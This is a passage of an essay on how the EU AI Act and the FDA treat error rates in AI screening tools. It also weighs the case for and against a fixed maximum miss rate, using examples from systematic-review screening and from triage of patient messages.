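The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of screening than the FDA does. Its list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, sorting job applications and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It is less clear whether a model that screens a clinic's ordinary inbox counts as emergency triage. Screening papers for a systematic review isn't on the list.

Providers of high-risk systems have several duties that concern error rates:

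- Article 9 requires them to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.
- Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for the groups of people it will affect.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and requires the provider to declare that level and the measures used.

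The duty to choose thresholds before testing is a strength, but the Act doesn't specify which measure to use or what level is appropriate, and these articles don't mention calibration. A provider could therefore try to declare overall accuracy and leave out the miss rate. Technical standards are meant to supply this detail, and for screening they should require providers to report the miss rate and the four counts.

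The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Until then, a hospital or employer that wants these figures has to ask for them in its contract with the provider. In hiring, even a mandatory audit may not provide them, since New York City's law requires auditors to report selection rates, not error rates.

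### Should there be a fixed maximum miss rate?

Neither the FDA nor the AI Act sets a general maximum error rate. Support for fixed limits comes mainly from people who work on systematic reviews. Madeyski and colleagues describe two examples: Wang and colleagues required at least 95% recall in a 2024 study, and Huotala and colleagues suggested aiming for 95% recall with about half of the flagged papers relevant. Cochrane also applies the same boundaries to every tool in its study.

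A common limit makes results easier to compare and stops a vendor from choosing a lenient one. It also protects people who have no say in what the limit is, such as patients who don't know that software reads their messages first.

Madeyski and colleagues prefer that the people affected set a limit for each review before the test, based on how much harm a missed paper would do. They suggest, for example, requiring the lower end of the interval for recall to be above 80%. If no tool passes, people should do the screening. The health service's screener, with a sensitivity between 85% and 94%, would meet the 80% requirement, but it failed the service's own stricter limit. The FDA's grid also supports varying the limit by use, because the required evidence would rise with the risk.

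One argument against a single figure is that the harm from a miss depends on what happens to cleared cases. Suppose a clinic leaves all night-time messages until the morning. A screener that alerts a doctor to 85% of the urgent ones would help patients, and the patients it misses would wait no longer than they do now, but a 95% minimum would prohibit it. In a clinic whose nurse misses only 2% of urgent messages, a screener that meets the same minimum could more than double the misses if it replaced the nurse's first reading.

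The stage at which misses are counted also matters. In two software-engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT missed 16 and 35 papers at the first stage. Only 2 and 4 of these still counted as lost evidence after the full-text stage, probably because the reviewers would have rejected the others anyway. A limit based on first-stage misses would have greatly overstated the model's harm to the final reviews.

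The strictness of a fixed limit also depends on how a miss is defined. In the ChatGPT Health study, most of the reported misses would not have counted as misses if the physicians had accepted care within 24 to 48 hours for asthma. A regulator that set a maximum miss rate would therefore also have to specify the cases, the reference standard and the answer format. It would need a limit on false alarms too.

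A rule can realistically include that much detail when the task is narrow and has a settled definition, as with the World Health Organization's minimum for tuberculosis screening tests. For patient messages, a better rule would require each service to publish its limit on the miss rate before the test, explain that limit by comparing it with what its staff miss now, and show that the whole interval for the measured miss rate lies below it. Small services would find this hard because they receive few urgent messages. They could pool their test cases or keep a person reading every message.
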